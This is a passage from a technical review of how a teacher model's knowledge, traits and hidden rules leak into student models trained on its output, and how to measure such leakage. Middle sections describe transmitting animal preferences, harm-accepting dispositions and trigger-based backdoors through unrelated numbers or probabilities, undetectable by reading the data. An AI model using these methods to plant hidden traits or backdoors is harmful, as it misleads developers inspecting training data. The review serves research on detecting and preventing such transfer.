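The damage is largely avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one pass on familiar questions, then penalised it for moving away from the output probabilities it had at that point. This cut the loss from about 15 points to about 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. In another experiment, they updated only the attention layers, which move information between positions in a text. The model still learned the question format, but it could answer only 1% of the unfamiliar questions it had trained on. Updating only these layers could suit a developer like talkie's, who wants a modern teacher's conversational ability but none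 of its facts. It would be useless for teaching a document's contents, because the student would not learn those either.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

A careful reader could find all of these facts in the training text. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a student can also acquire a trait from text unrelated to that trait. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They removed explicit references to the animal from the teacher's output and fine-tuned a student on what remained. The student often came to prefer the same animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), which summarises the design, gives "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" as an example of a student's reply when asked for its favourite animal.

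The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and Cloud and colleagues also found it in Qwen2.5-7B. But the preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. The researchers concluded that the teacher and student generally need to start from the same model, and proved a theorem that helps explain why.

The idea of the proof needs only a little algebra. Let θ₀ be the weights that both models start from. Some extra training gives the teacher its trait and moves its weights to θ₀ + εΔ, where Δ is the direction of the change and ε its small size. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by about εJΔ, where the matrix J describes how those outputs respond to small changes in the weights. Suppose a student with weights θ₀ takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. With step size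 η, its weights change by

δ = ηε JᵀJΔ.

The part of this change that points in the teacher's direction is

δ·Δ = ηε ‖JΔ‖².

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's direction, whatever the inputs are about. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the same result in terms of distance. The step changes the student's squared distance from the teacher by ‖δ‖² − 2ε δ·Δ, so a small enough step brings the student closer whenever δ·Δ is positive.

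If the student starts from different weights than the teacher, its outputs respond differently to changes in those weights, so the product is no longer a square and can have either sign. The proof also covers only small changes, and it guarantees a direction but does not determine how much of any particular trait will pass to the student.

### How much the starting model matters

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested which similarities between teacher and student matter for subliminal learning. They used versions of Pythia-160M, a small open model, that differ in their random initial weights, the order of their training documents, or both. They fine-tuned teachers to favour an animal, then trained students on the teachers' number sequences and control students on numbers from unmodified models. Across many training settings, they measured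 how much more probability each student gave to the animal's name than its control did.

| What teacher and student share | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not document order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Document order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither initial weights nor document order | 19% | 0.8 points |
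| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Some transfer occurred in every condition, so shared initial weights are not necessary, but the effect was far smaller without them. The medians overstate transfer in the weaker conditions because they exclude every run that failed to beat all the controls. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often required long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

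Tang and colleagues found transfer when they updated all of Pythia's weights, so the effect does not depend on LoRA, contrary to the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA, which most work on the subject uses, is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains small added matrices instead of the model's own weights.

They also found that part of the hidden signal can lie in how often numbers appear. They counted how often each number came first in the teacher's sequences, then built new sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. In Pythia, the random sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer. A person reading a few sequences would notice nothing, but a statistical comparison with an unmodified model's numbers could reveal the difference. In OLMo, the random sequences produced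 only 5% to 36% of the original transfer, and Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano. Simple counts would probably miss much of the signal in those models.

### Correct answers that change a student's choices

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained students on correct, step-by-step answers to science questions, which is much closer to ordinary practice than training on random numbers. They trained two versions of the teacher, Qwen3-32B, on 22 scenarios, one to accept a risk of harm to people and the other to avoid it. Both versions answered the same questions from a pool of 16,364 in science, technology and mathematics. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version of the teacher could answer correctly, so the training data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

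They then trained students from other model families on these answers and tested them on ManagerBench, in which a model must choose between meeting a business goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. A Qwen2.5-7B student avoided harm in 58.7% of cases when trained on answers from the harm-avoiding teacher and in 31.0% when trained on answers from the harm-accepting one. For Granite-4.1-8B, an IBM model, the figures were 51.5% and 28.1%. The gaps of 27.7 and 23.5 points are not much smaller than the 31.4-point gap between the teachers.

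Teachers built from a Mistral model had weaker effects, and almost none on Granite. Two tests of whether the students would comply with harmful requests showed no consistent pattern. The students seem to have picked up a specific way of trading off goals against harm rather than a general disregard for safety.

Much of the signal was in a few words. Tang and Yen looked for positions where the two teachers, given the same preceding text, would have chosen different next tokens. These made up about 2% of the answers and often involved ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Excluding them from training reduced the gap from 27.7 to 19.6 points for the Qwen student and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Excluding the same number of random positions did not have this effect. Having another model paraphrase the answers did not remove the difference between the students.

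These large effects between different model lines are hard to reconcile with the tiny ones that Tang and colleagues measured. The type of data may explain the difference, though neither team tested this. Thousands of long, reasoned answers contain many small choices of wording and emphasis that might affect different models in similar ways, while a preference for the number 782 probably affects only closely related models.

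### Why related models make better teachers

The relationship between the models also affects how useful synthetic data is in general. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) had four models write text with no prompt, then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on about 5 million tokens from each. The student improved most when it trained on its own text. Text from Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model of the same generation, came second. Text from the more capable Qwen3-8B helped less, and text from Llama 3.2, a model from another company, often did harm.

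A Llama student gained no more from the Qwen text than from its own, and on some tests it gained less, so the Qwen text was not simply better. The Qwen student also did not benefit most from the text it found most predictable. It gave nearly the same average probability to one set of Llama text and one set of its own text, but only its own text improved its reasoning.

A student that trains on its own output receives no outside facts, so these gains must come from abilities it already had. Alemohammad and colleagues explain that training on compatible text makes such abilities easier to use. They did not measure how the different texts changed the student's weights, and they compared only a few small models, so the ranking may not hold more widely. But the finding makes it harder to measure leakage by test scores, because a student can improve after training on a teacher's text without learning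 anything from the teacher's knowledge or the source document.

### Sampled text compared with full probabilities

A student can learn much more about rare words from logit distillation than from sampled text. Suppose the teacher, continuing a sentence about the *Titanic*, gives the word "sank" a probability of 1 in 1,000. A student would have to read about a thousand sampled continuations to see the word once, but logit distillation passes on its probability every time. The written text could be completely grounded while the probabilities leaked the fact that the ship sank.

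Tang and colleagues found this kind of leak in experiments where the students wrote text unrelated to the trait and the teacher supplied only its next-token probabilities. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The signal was partly visible, since the teacher put words related to the animal among its ten most likely tokens more than a hundred times as often as the unmodified model did. Removing 43 animal-name tokens from the training target sharply reduced transfer. Some transfer remained between copies of the same model, but almost none did when Pythia-160M taught a larger Pythia model.

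In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov and colleagues found that students trained on a tainted teacher's answers to general questions gained an average of 4.8 points on GPQA. Adding the teacher's probabilities to the sampled text produced the same average gain.

Students trained on 3,000 of the tainted teacher's number sequences gained an average of 3.2 points on GPQA, but most of that gain may be unrelated to the test's answers. The smallest student gained 3.5 points from the tainted teacher's numbers and 2.0 points from an untainted teacher's, a difference of three questions. The students also started close to the 25% expected from guessing on a four-choice test, and at that level a small change in answering habits can easily move the score.

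The results on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, are stronger. After training on number sequences from a teacher trained for the test, the smallest student rose from 50.0% to 56.3%. With an ordinary teacher, it fell to 47.4%. The first teacher had seen only the practice questions, not the test questions, so the student got better at this type of question rather than learning particular answers. Two students from Google's Gemma family gained almost nothing.

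A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model behave differently when its input contains a trigger. Mansurov and colleagues trained teachers to refuse any request that contained certain words or numbers, and the teachers refused almost all such requests. Students trained on the teachers' sampled text refused only 1.7% of them on average, slightly less than untrained models. Students trained on the teachers' probabilities refused 20.5% on average, and one refused 85.5%. A teacher's normal text rarely reveals a rule that applies only when the trigger is present, but the teacher's probabilities may still reveal it.

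*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) suggests that sampled text can pass on a backdoor if there is enough of it. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student that learned from the teacher's probabilities on 90,000 number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name, averaged over three runs, and never for prompts with a man's name. A student that learned from the sampled numbers alone needed 4.5 million sequences, and its rate peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%. Mansurov and colleagues' 3,000 sequences may therefore have been too few, though the comparison is rough because the two studies built their teachers differently.

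The same paper contains the clearest test of whether a student can learn something entirely new this way. The researchers generated a random formula that turns four whole numbers into four others, and used 50,000 examples to teach it to a Qwen model, which served as the teacher. The teacher then wrote 250,000 continuations of word lists and 10,000 answers to general instructions. The researchers filtered out digits and words related to the task, and trained the student, a copy of the original Qwen model, on the rest.

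When the student was trained on the teacher's probabilities, its predictions accounted for 38% of the variation in the formula's results, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best straight-line fit. When it was trained on sampled text, its predictions accounted for none of the variation, though it did learn to reply with four whole numbers, which the original model almost never did.

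| What the teacher had learned | Effect on student through sampled text | Effect on student through probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to GPQA questions (Mansurov and colleagues) | +4.8 points | +4.8 points |
| Refusal when triggered (Mansurov and colleagues) | 1.7% refusals | 20.5% refusals |
| French after a woman's name (Dubiński and colleagues) | 8.5% in French, from 4.5 million sequences | 23.5% in French, from 90,000 sequences |
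| A random formula (Dubiński and colleagues) | 0% of variation explained | 38% of variation explained |

Sampled text passed on an ability much more easily when the student already had a weak form of it. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters in phrases, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. A student trained on those answers improved from 27.3% to 44.1% at counting letters, while a student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%. A student from a different model family did not improve.

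When the researchers trained only the attention layers of both teacher and student, accuracy rose to 59.8%. The same technique kept stated facts out of the student in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, but here it strengthened hidden transfer. Training only the attention layers also does not always keep out new knowledge, since Dubiński and colleagues' teacher learned the random formula that way.

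### Whether facts about the world can pass unseen

These studies show that preferences, dispositions, skills, test performance and conditional rules can pass to a student. None of them shows a specific fact about the world, such as the sinking of the *Titanic*, passing to a student through unrelated text.

*Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (Behrens and Zdeborová, 2025) provides the closest evidence on individual facts. A GPT-2 teacher memorised 6,000 sequences of random numbers, each paired at random with one of 1,000 labels, so there was no pattern to discover. A student with the same architecture then trained on the teacher's probabilities for 80% of the sequences. It gave the correct label for 65.2% of the sequences it had never seen, compared with 0.1% expected from guessing. A student trained on only 20% of the sequences labelled 21.3% of the rest correctly.

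A simple linear model shows how this is possible. Suppose the teacher has 1,000 weights and has memorised random yes-or-no labels for 1,500 inputs. Its raw score for each input is a weighted sum, so every score gives the student one equation in the 1,000 unknown weights. A student that sees the scores for 1,200 inputs can solve for all the weights and label the other 300 exactly as the teacher would. If it sees only the yes-or-no labels, it can do no better than guess on those 300.

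Memorised information did leak to the student, but the conditions favoured it. The student received probabilities for all 1,000 labels, smoothed to make small differences more visible, and it was trained and tested on the same kind of task. A student trained on sampled text about one subject gets far less information about what its teacher has memorised about another.

The proof for models with shared starting weights does not rule out the transfer of facts. If a teacher differed from its student only in knowing that the *Titanic* sank, a step towards the teacher's weights could transfer some of that knowledge. But an ordinary strong teacher has different weights and knows millions of things that the student does not, so any push towards one fact would probably be tiny. The random formula also failed to pass through 260,000 sampled texts, even between copies of the same model, which suggests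 that new content is much harder to transmit than a preference.

A fairly simple experiment could test directly whether a student learns facts from text that doesn't mention them. Researchers could teach invented facts to one copy of a model, have it write about other subjects, train a second copy on that text, and quiz the second copy on the facts. Until someone finds such an effect, a developer who trains on text sampled from an unrelated teacher has more reason to worry about facts that the text states or clearly hints at than about hidden ones. With logit distillation, checking the text is not enough, because the probabilities can reveal facts that the teacher never wrote down.

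## Measuring leakage in the generated text

A developer can look for leakage in the teacher's text before any student trains on it. The basic measurement takes three steps: split the text into single claims, test each claim against the source document, and check whether the unsupported claims are true. The true ones are leaked knowledge and the false ones are inventions. The leakage rate is

L = (unsupported claims that are true) / (all claims).

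One of the five statements in the *Titanic* example is a leak, so L is 20%. If the teacher had also claimed that the ship docked in New York on 17 April, L would fall to about 17%, because an invention increases the number of statements but not the number of leaks.

Claims that contradict the source also count as unsupported. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of hand-labelled summaries, gives the example of a passage that says water has a smell. A summary that calls water odourless is true but unfaithful to the passage. It is a leak under the definition above, because the teacher has corrected the passage from memory.

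### Splitting text into claims

The usual way to split text comes from *FActScore* (2023), a measure of accuracy in long texts. It breaks each text into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and reports the share that a chosen source supports. Splitting matters because one sentence can mix grounded and leaked information, as in "The *Titanic*, which later sank, called at Cherbourg."

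*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, lists the assumptions behind the measure. One is that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, which fails for borderline deductions such as "She will call at a French port". Another is that every fact matters equally, so the ship's sinking counts no more than its owner's name. A wordy teacher can also look better than a concise one. Fifteen leaks among 1,000 claims give a rate of 1.5%, and fifteen among 3,000 give 0.5%, though the student reads the same number of leaked facts. Leaks per document are therefore worth reporting as well.

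Splitting can also destroy information. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph that mixes up two men named Dick Hanley, one from American football and one a swimmer. Wikipedia supports each claim about one man or the other, so the paragraph gets a perfect score even though it misleads the reader. Splitting can hide leaks in a similar way. If the splitting model reduces "the ill-fated liner leaves on Wednesday" to "the liner leaves on Wednesday", it removes the hint about the sinking before anyone checks the claim. Questions such as "Why were there too few lifeboats?" are even harder to handle because they make no direct claim, so the splitter has to turn the premise into one.

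### Checking claims against the source

An entailment checker is a model trained to decide whether a document supports a claim. One example is Vectara's HHEM, which *GSAR* (2026) describes as a classifier with a yes-or-no output. Alternatively, a general language model can act as the judge. Checking one claim at a time suits both tools, because *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) found that current models have some ability to detect errors in a text but are weaker at locating them.

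A judge needs careful instructions, because it may also have learned that the *Titanic* sank and accept the claim for that reason. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tests medical claims against quotations from clinical guidelines, tells the judge not to use outside knowledge. The judge must also say whether a faulty claim overstates a point in the quotation or adds one that the quotation doesn't mention. Added points are the better place to look for leakage, because an overstatement may come from careless reading. Examples can also help the judge. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports that judges agreed much better with people after seeing a few human-labelled responses to the same source.

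Developers also need to know how a benchmark treats true additions. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) explains that LLM-AggreFact, a widely used collection of 11 human-labelled datasets, counts a true claim as unsupported if the document doesn't entail it. Bao and colleagues instead labelled an addition "benign" if world knowledge, common sense or logic supported it and a reader would accept it. When they scored automatic detectors, they counted summaries with only benign additions as free of hallucination. A checker tuned to that standard would ignore the claims that matter for leakage.

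The best checkers still make many mistakes. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested a three-model system on all 29,320 test claims in LLM-AggreFact. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported claims, was 79.5%, level with the best published result. Guessing would give 50%. Hobbs and Hinson sell the system, but they froze it before the test and released its predictions. The table shows how it compared with its component models on a sample of 2,992 claims.

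| Checker | Supported claims wrongly flagged | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| Combined system | 17.5% | 77.5% |
| First specialised model | 10.5% | 67.8% |
| Second specialised model | 11.0% | 66.6% |
| General frontier model | 20.3% | 79.5% |

Models with similar overall scores can make different errors. Do Rosario and Atef gave 495 claims to GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model from OpenAI, and to Jev, a far cheaper model that outputs only a decision and its probability. Astra's balanced accuracy was 73.8% and Jev's was 73.3%. But Astra accepted 14% of the unsupported claims and Jev accepted 23%, so Jev would miss more leaked facts. With more reasoning effort, Astra still accepted 13%.

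### How often current models go beyond the document

Vectara runs a public ranking based on more than 7,700 articles. Vectara says its prompt tells each model to summarise an article using only the information in it, without inference or internal knowledge, and HHEM then checks the summary. Hobbs and Hinson report that in late October 2026, between 6.5% and 19.2% of the summaries by the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI failed this check. Newer models were not consistently better. The failure rate was 12.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

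These figures are not leakage rates. They count whole summaries, so one bad claim among ten makes the entire summary a failure. They include HHEM's mistakes and don't separate true additions from invented ones. The ban on inference may also penalise statements that follow from the article.

The evidence is mixed on whether models with more factual knowledge keep less closely to a supplied document. Google's researchers tested models on both in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025). Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% of factual questions correctly from memory, compared with 63.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but scored lower on keeping to a supplied document, at 69.0% against 74.2%. However, OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% from memory and only 36.2% on documents, so factual knowledge is not the only factor.

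Developers often check synthetic training data only for errors. In *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo turned 265 articles and short books into 455 million tokens of training text. The researchers read a few of the books, fact-checked some of the text generated from them, and found nothing false. This is useful evidence against invention, but a true fact that GPT-4 Turbo added from its own knowledge would have passed the same check.

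### Correcting for the checker's mistakes

When leakage is rare, most of the claims a checker flags are false alarms. As an invented example, suppose a teacher writes 1,000 claims, of which 20 are unsupported. Suppose also that the checker flags 80% of unsupported claims (its hit rate, h) and 20% of supported ones (its false-alarm rate, f), rates close to those of the frontier model in the table above. It will flag 16 of the 20 unsupported claims and 196 of the 980 supported ones. That is 212 flagged claims, for a raw figure of 21.2%, more than ten times the true 2%.

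If u is the true share of unsupported claims and r the share flagged, then on average r = hu + f(1 − u). Solving for u gives

u = (r − f) / (h − f).

Here that gives (0.212 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.02, the correct value. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges. The next table applies the same invented checker to other teachers.

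| Unsupported claims per 1,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Raw rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200 | 20.0% |
| 20 | 16 | 196 | 21.2% |
| 100 | 80 | 180 | 26.0% |
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 50.0% |

A teacher that adds nothing to the source would still have a fifth of its claims flagged as unsupported. These false alarms distort the measured rate of leakage more than that of invention. If 15 of the 20 unsupported claims are true and 5 are false, the real leakage rate is 1.5%. A developer who fact-checks all 212 flagged claims will find that 12 of the 16 correctly flagged ones are true. But the 196 false alarms come from the source, so they will also be true if the source is accurate. The developer would then count 208 leaks and report a rate of 20.8%.

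In this example, the corrected figure is too uncertain to show whether the teacher added anything. The uncertainty formula from Lee, Zeng and colleagues gives a 95% interval for u of zero to about 6%, even if the developer knows h and f exactly. If the developer estimated f from 500 hand-labelled supported claims, the upper end rises to about 9%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that the correction becomes unstable when the checker is weak, because h − f is then small.

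Having people check the 212 flagged claims against the document works better. They would discard the false alarms and be left with 12 true additions. Dividing by the hit rate to account for missed leaks gives 12 / 0.80 = 15, the correct number. This takes more work, but false alarms no longer dominate the result.

Dividing by 0.80 is only right if the judge catches true additions as often as false ones. It may catch fewer true ones, because a judge that learned about the sinking in training is more likely to let it pass than an invented docking. If the judge caught only 40% of the true additions, people would find six of the fifteen, and the estimate would be 0.75% instead of 1.5%. A developer should therefore measure how often the judge catches claims that are true but absent from the source.

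Error rates from a public benchmark are not a safe substitute. Hobbs and Hinson's system wrongly flagged 4% of supported claims in one dataset and 39.5% in another. If the checker's real false-alarm rate in the example were 5%, it would flag 65 claims. A developer who assumed a false-alarm rate of 20% would then get a corrected rate of −22.5%, which is impossible.

A checker that rarely flags anything can also understate leakage. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an automatic judge of customer transactions that caught only about a fifth of known types of defect and reported no defects in one set of conversations. It concludes that a near-zero rate from such a judge is almost no evidence about the true rate. Before trusting a clean result, a developer should plant known leaks in the data and measure how many the checker finds.

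### Answering with and without the document

Claim checking can show that the source supports an answer, but not that the teacher got the answer from the source. A modern teacher model can say when the *Titanic* left Southampton without reading the 1912 source paragraph, so a correct date isn't evidence that it used the paragraph. To find such cases, a developer can ask each question twice, with the document (open-book) and without it (closed-book). If the teacher is right both times, its open-book answer could have come from either the document or what it already knew.

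Models can often answer questions about a document without seeing it. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LastingBench*, withheld the documents from three standard reading tests. GPT-4o still gave the exact answer to 41% of the questions in HotpotQA and 27% in MuSiQue, the hardest of the three to answer from memory. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly answered 51.3% of the questions about their 265 texts without the texts and 86.1% with them. Each question had four choices, so random guessing would get 25% right. If GPT-4 guessed at random on the questions it couldn't otherwise answer, it could answer about 35% without guessing.

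The comparison can also expose answers that the document doesn't support. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) describes a model that is asked who wrote *Romeo and Juliet* and given a biography of Shakespeare that mentions only *Hamlet*. The correct answer must come from the model's memory. The paper suggests looking for answers that stay the same when the document is removed, though answers would also stay the same if the document agreed with the model's memory.

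*Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models Track* (Kanoulas, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition at TREC, a long-running programme for evaluating search systems, whose organisers used this comparison to choose their questions. The competition was meant to test whether a system could pick the right expert from more than a thousand specialised models. No such collection existed, so the organisers simulated one. A single shared model wrote all the answers, but each "expert" could see only its own cluster of web pages. If the shared model answered from memory, the finance expert could answer questions about films, and the differences between the experts would disappear.

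The organisers instructed the model to use only the retrieved pages, and it sometimes complied by replying "No result found". But earlier work had shown that models follow instructions imperfectly and often add knowledge from training, so the organisers also filtered the queries. They took search queries from Bing, each with a page that a user had clicked, and had the model answer with and without that page. GPT-4o compared the two answers, and the organisers kept only the 9,989 queries where the page had meaningfully changed the answer.

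The organisers considered this filter more robust than instructions, and it is more robust for choosing questions. But a changed answer shows only that the page made a difference. The model might take one fact from the page and add three from memory, perhaps because a name on the page prompted it to recall them. The organisers also added 4,961 longer research questions, a third of the total, without filtering them. They assumed that a general model would struggle with these questions without documents.

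For the final test, human assessors wrote 50 questions that GPT-4o, GPT-5 nano and Phi-4 answered poorly, although the web pages contained a good answer. The organisers obtained reference answers for 37 of them, and the simulated experts gave at least one relevant answer to only 16 of those 37. This suggests that strict filtering has a drawback, because questions that a model can't answer from memory may also be hard to answer with retrieved pages.

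Filtering also makes a question set less suitable for estimating leakage, because it removes the famous subjects, where a teacher's memory is most likely to interfere. A teacher could do well on the remaining questions and still leak often on an ordinary mix of documents.

A wrong closed-book answer doesn't prove that the teacher lacks the knowledge either, because it might answer correctly if the question were worded differently. Fang and colleagues found that wording had large effects even when the models had the documents. On one test, rephrasing the questions lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.83 to 0.50 but raised Phi-4's from 0.63 to 0.80. They interpret the falls as signs of memorisation, but the rises suggest that some of the variation is just sensitivity to wording. Asking each closed-book question in several ways would reduce this problem.

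### Altering the document

A developer can remove the ambiguity by altering the source, as Longpre and colleagues did, and counting how often the teacher restores the real fact. Suppose the altered newspaper paragraph says that the *Titanic* leaves on Friday, 12 April, instead of Wednesday, 10 April. If the teacher writes "10 April", the date came from its memory, because the paragraph no longer contains it. The restoration rate is the number of restored facts divided by the number of altered ones.

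The change must be consistent throughout, because a teacher that repeats an old date left in a caption may just be copying the caption. Facts that follow from the altered one should change too. The paragraph gives no arrival date, but it says that the ship will arrive a week after sailing, so the new arrival date is 19 April. A teacher that answers "17 April" has either worked from the real sailing date or remembered the real schedule.

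Fang and colleagues automated such changes to make reading tests harder to answer from memory. They had a reasoning model find the passages needed for each answer, rewrote those passages to contradict the real facts, and put them back into the document. Most models then scored lower, and DeepSeek-V3's score on HotpotQA fell by 30%. Replacing the answers with random alternatives reduced scores less.

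However, a lower score does not measure the restoration rate, because a model might also fail when a rewritten passage is confusing or no longer fits the rest of the document. Only answers that give the original fact suggest that the model relied on memory.

In another test, the researchers left the document unchanged and altered the question so that the original answer was no longer correct. Claude 3 Haiku still gave the original answer to 40% of the HotpotQA questions and GPT-4o to 18%. This is weaker evidence of memory, because the original answer was still in the document and the models might have taken it from there by misreading the question.

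The replacement should also be believable. Sun and colleagues found that models rely more on memory when a passage is absurd. A test full of changes like Fang and colleagues' example, which replaces "Dubai" with "Mars", would therefore exaggerate how often the teacher overrides an ordinary document.

Developers should measure leakage with the same prompt they will use to generate the training data. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) tested models on claims paired with fabricated counter-evidence, but told them to use both the evidence and their internal knowledge. A model that relied on its internal knowledge was following instructions, so its behaviour would be weak evidence of how often it leaks when told to use only the document.

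Altering facts can't show what the teacher adds on points the document doesn't cover. Deleting facts would test this more directly. A developer could remove the sentence about Cherbourg and Queenstown, ask the teacher for a full account of the voyage, and count how often the two ports still appear. Each appearance would be a leak, and a word search could find it without a checker. The deleted facts would be only a sample of what the teacher could add, and events after the article's date, such as the sinking, can't be deleted because the article never included them.

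### Topic, emphasis and style

All of these tests can miss leakage through the choice of topic. If a teacher generates too many questions about the *Titanic*'s lifeboats but all the answers come from the article, the leakage rate is zero. If the developer changes the number of lifeboats in the article, the teacher's answers may contain the new number.

Omissions are equally hard to see. *FActScore* measures how many of the stated facts have support, but not how many of the source's facts appear, and the leakage rate doesn't measure this either. If the 1912 article called the ship unsinkable, a teacher trained on text about the sinking might leave that out. The student would then learn a version of 1912 altered by hindsight, even though the source supported every claim it read.

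To detect such patterns, a developer has to compare many outputs. One approach is to measure each topic's share of the source and its share of the teacher's text. If lifeboats fill 1% of the articles and 20% of the questions, something other than the articles is guiding the teacher's choice of topics. That could be hindsight or an ordinary interest in safety. To tell which, the developer would need to compare the teacher's questions with those of a writer who doesn't know about the sinking.

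Leaked style is easier to detect than leaked facts, but harder to interpret. A classifier like the one Li and colleagues trained to identify a student's teacher could distinguish a modern teacher's text from genuine prose from 1912. But it could do this just by counting bulleted lists, so its success wouldn't show whether the teacher had passed on any facts.

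## Measuring leakage in the trained student

A developer needs to test the student as well as its training data, because even a perfect count of leaked claims in the data would not show what the student learned. The student may not retain a fact that appears only once in the data, and under logit distillation it can learn facts that never appear in the text. It may also have learned a fact before the teacher generated any data.

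Prior knowledge is the hardest of these problems to deal with in an ordinary student. If a student trained on the April 1912 newspaper correctly answers that the *Titanic* sank, the information probably came from its original training text. Historical language models mostly avoid this problem. A model with a 1913 cutoff should have no information about the First World War, so any correct answer about the war is possible evidence of leakage, though it could also be a lucky guess or come from misdated training text.

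### Surprise at later events

Luo and colleagues built a test called HISTORY-EVENT to check whether TypewriterLM and other historical models respect their cutoffs. It contains 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, taken from Wikipedia's timelines. The first measure is how surprising a model finds each event. The researchers put a description of the event and its year into a fixed sentence, add up the model's surprise at each token, and divide by the length of the text:

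BPB = NLL / (ln 2 × number of bytes).

BPB stands for bits per byte. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the sum of −ln p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token. Dividing by ln 2 converts the sum to bits, and dividing by the number of bytes allows comparison between models that tokenize text differently. A 100-byte description that scores 1.2 BPB has a total NLL of 120 bits, so the model gave the whole description a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰.

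The historical models' surprise began to rise around their cutoffs and stayed higher afterwards. Llama 3.1, a modern model, showed no such rise. Levine and colleagues had found a similar pattern when they tested talkie on nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". The model's surprise increased most for events in the 1950s and 1960s, then levelled off.

Luo and colleagues also give averages before and after instruction tuning, which for talkie included the two stages that used Claude. The base version of talkie averaged 1.14 bits per byte on events before its cutoff and 1.61 on later ones, a ratio of 1.41. The tuned version averaged 1.32 and 1.87, a ratio of 1.42. If Claude had taught talkie a lot about later events, the ratio should have fallen.

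The ratio is more useful than the raw scores because tuning can change how well a model predicts this kind of sentence in general. After one version of TypewriterLM was tuned on only 1,030 examples, its average surprise score for events before its cutoff rose from 1.24 to 1.96, but its ratio stayed at 1.30. The model had not lost knowledge of those events, since it could answer more questions about them than before.

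But an average over hundreds of events can't detect a small leak. Suppose tuning taught talkie nine in every thousand later events so well that they became no more surprising than earlier ones. Its average surprise on later events would fall only from 1.870 to about 1.865.

### Asking about the events

The second measure, recall, can detect single facts. Luo and colleagues described each event to a model, asked whether the model knew about it, and asked for an explanation and the year. They excluded descriptions that contained a year and events that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a modern Google model, could not date and explain correctly, which left 1,744 questions.

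Gemini then marked the answers by two standards. The strict standard required the correct year and some correct information that was not in the description. The relaxed standard required only the extra information. For example, suppose a model with a 1900 cutoff is told that the *Titanic* sinks, and replies that a great liner struck ice in the Atlantic. The reply would pass the relaxed standard but fail the strict one because it gives no year.

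In the table, "earlier" and "later" mean before and after each model's cutoff. The counts in the last column are calculated from the rounded percentages.

| Model | Parameters and cutoff | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 13 billion, 1930 | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.3% (3 of 1,025) |
| talkie, tuned | 13 billion, 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.9% (9 of 1,025) |
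| TypewriterLM, base | 7.24 billion, 1913 | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.4% (5 of 1,168) |
| TypewriterLM, tuned on 1,030 examples | 7.24 billion, 1913 | 3.6% | 20.5% | 0.3% (3 or 4 of 1,168) |
| TypewriterLM, tuned on 287,860 examples | 7.24 billion, 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.6% (7 of 1,168) |
| GPT-1900, tuned | 3.29 billion, 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.2% (2 or 3 of 1,246) |

Only one answer about a later event passed the strict standard. It came from the TypewriterLM version tuned on the larger set.

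The leakage measured in talkie tripled after tuning, but only from about three events to about nine. If tuning had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large between 3% and 15% of the time, depending on how many of the three events are also among the nine. A researcher comparing two separate samples would need about 2,600 questions in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.3% to 0.9% at the usual 5% significance level.

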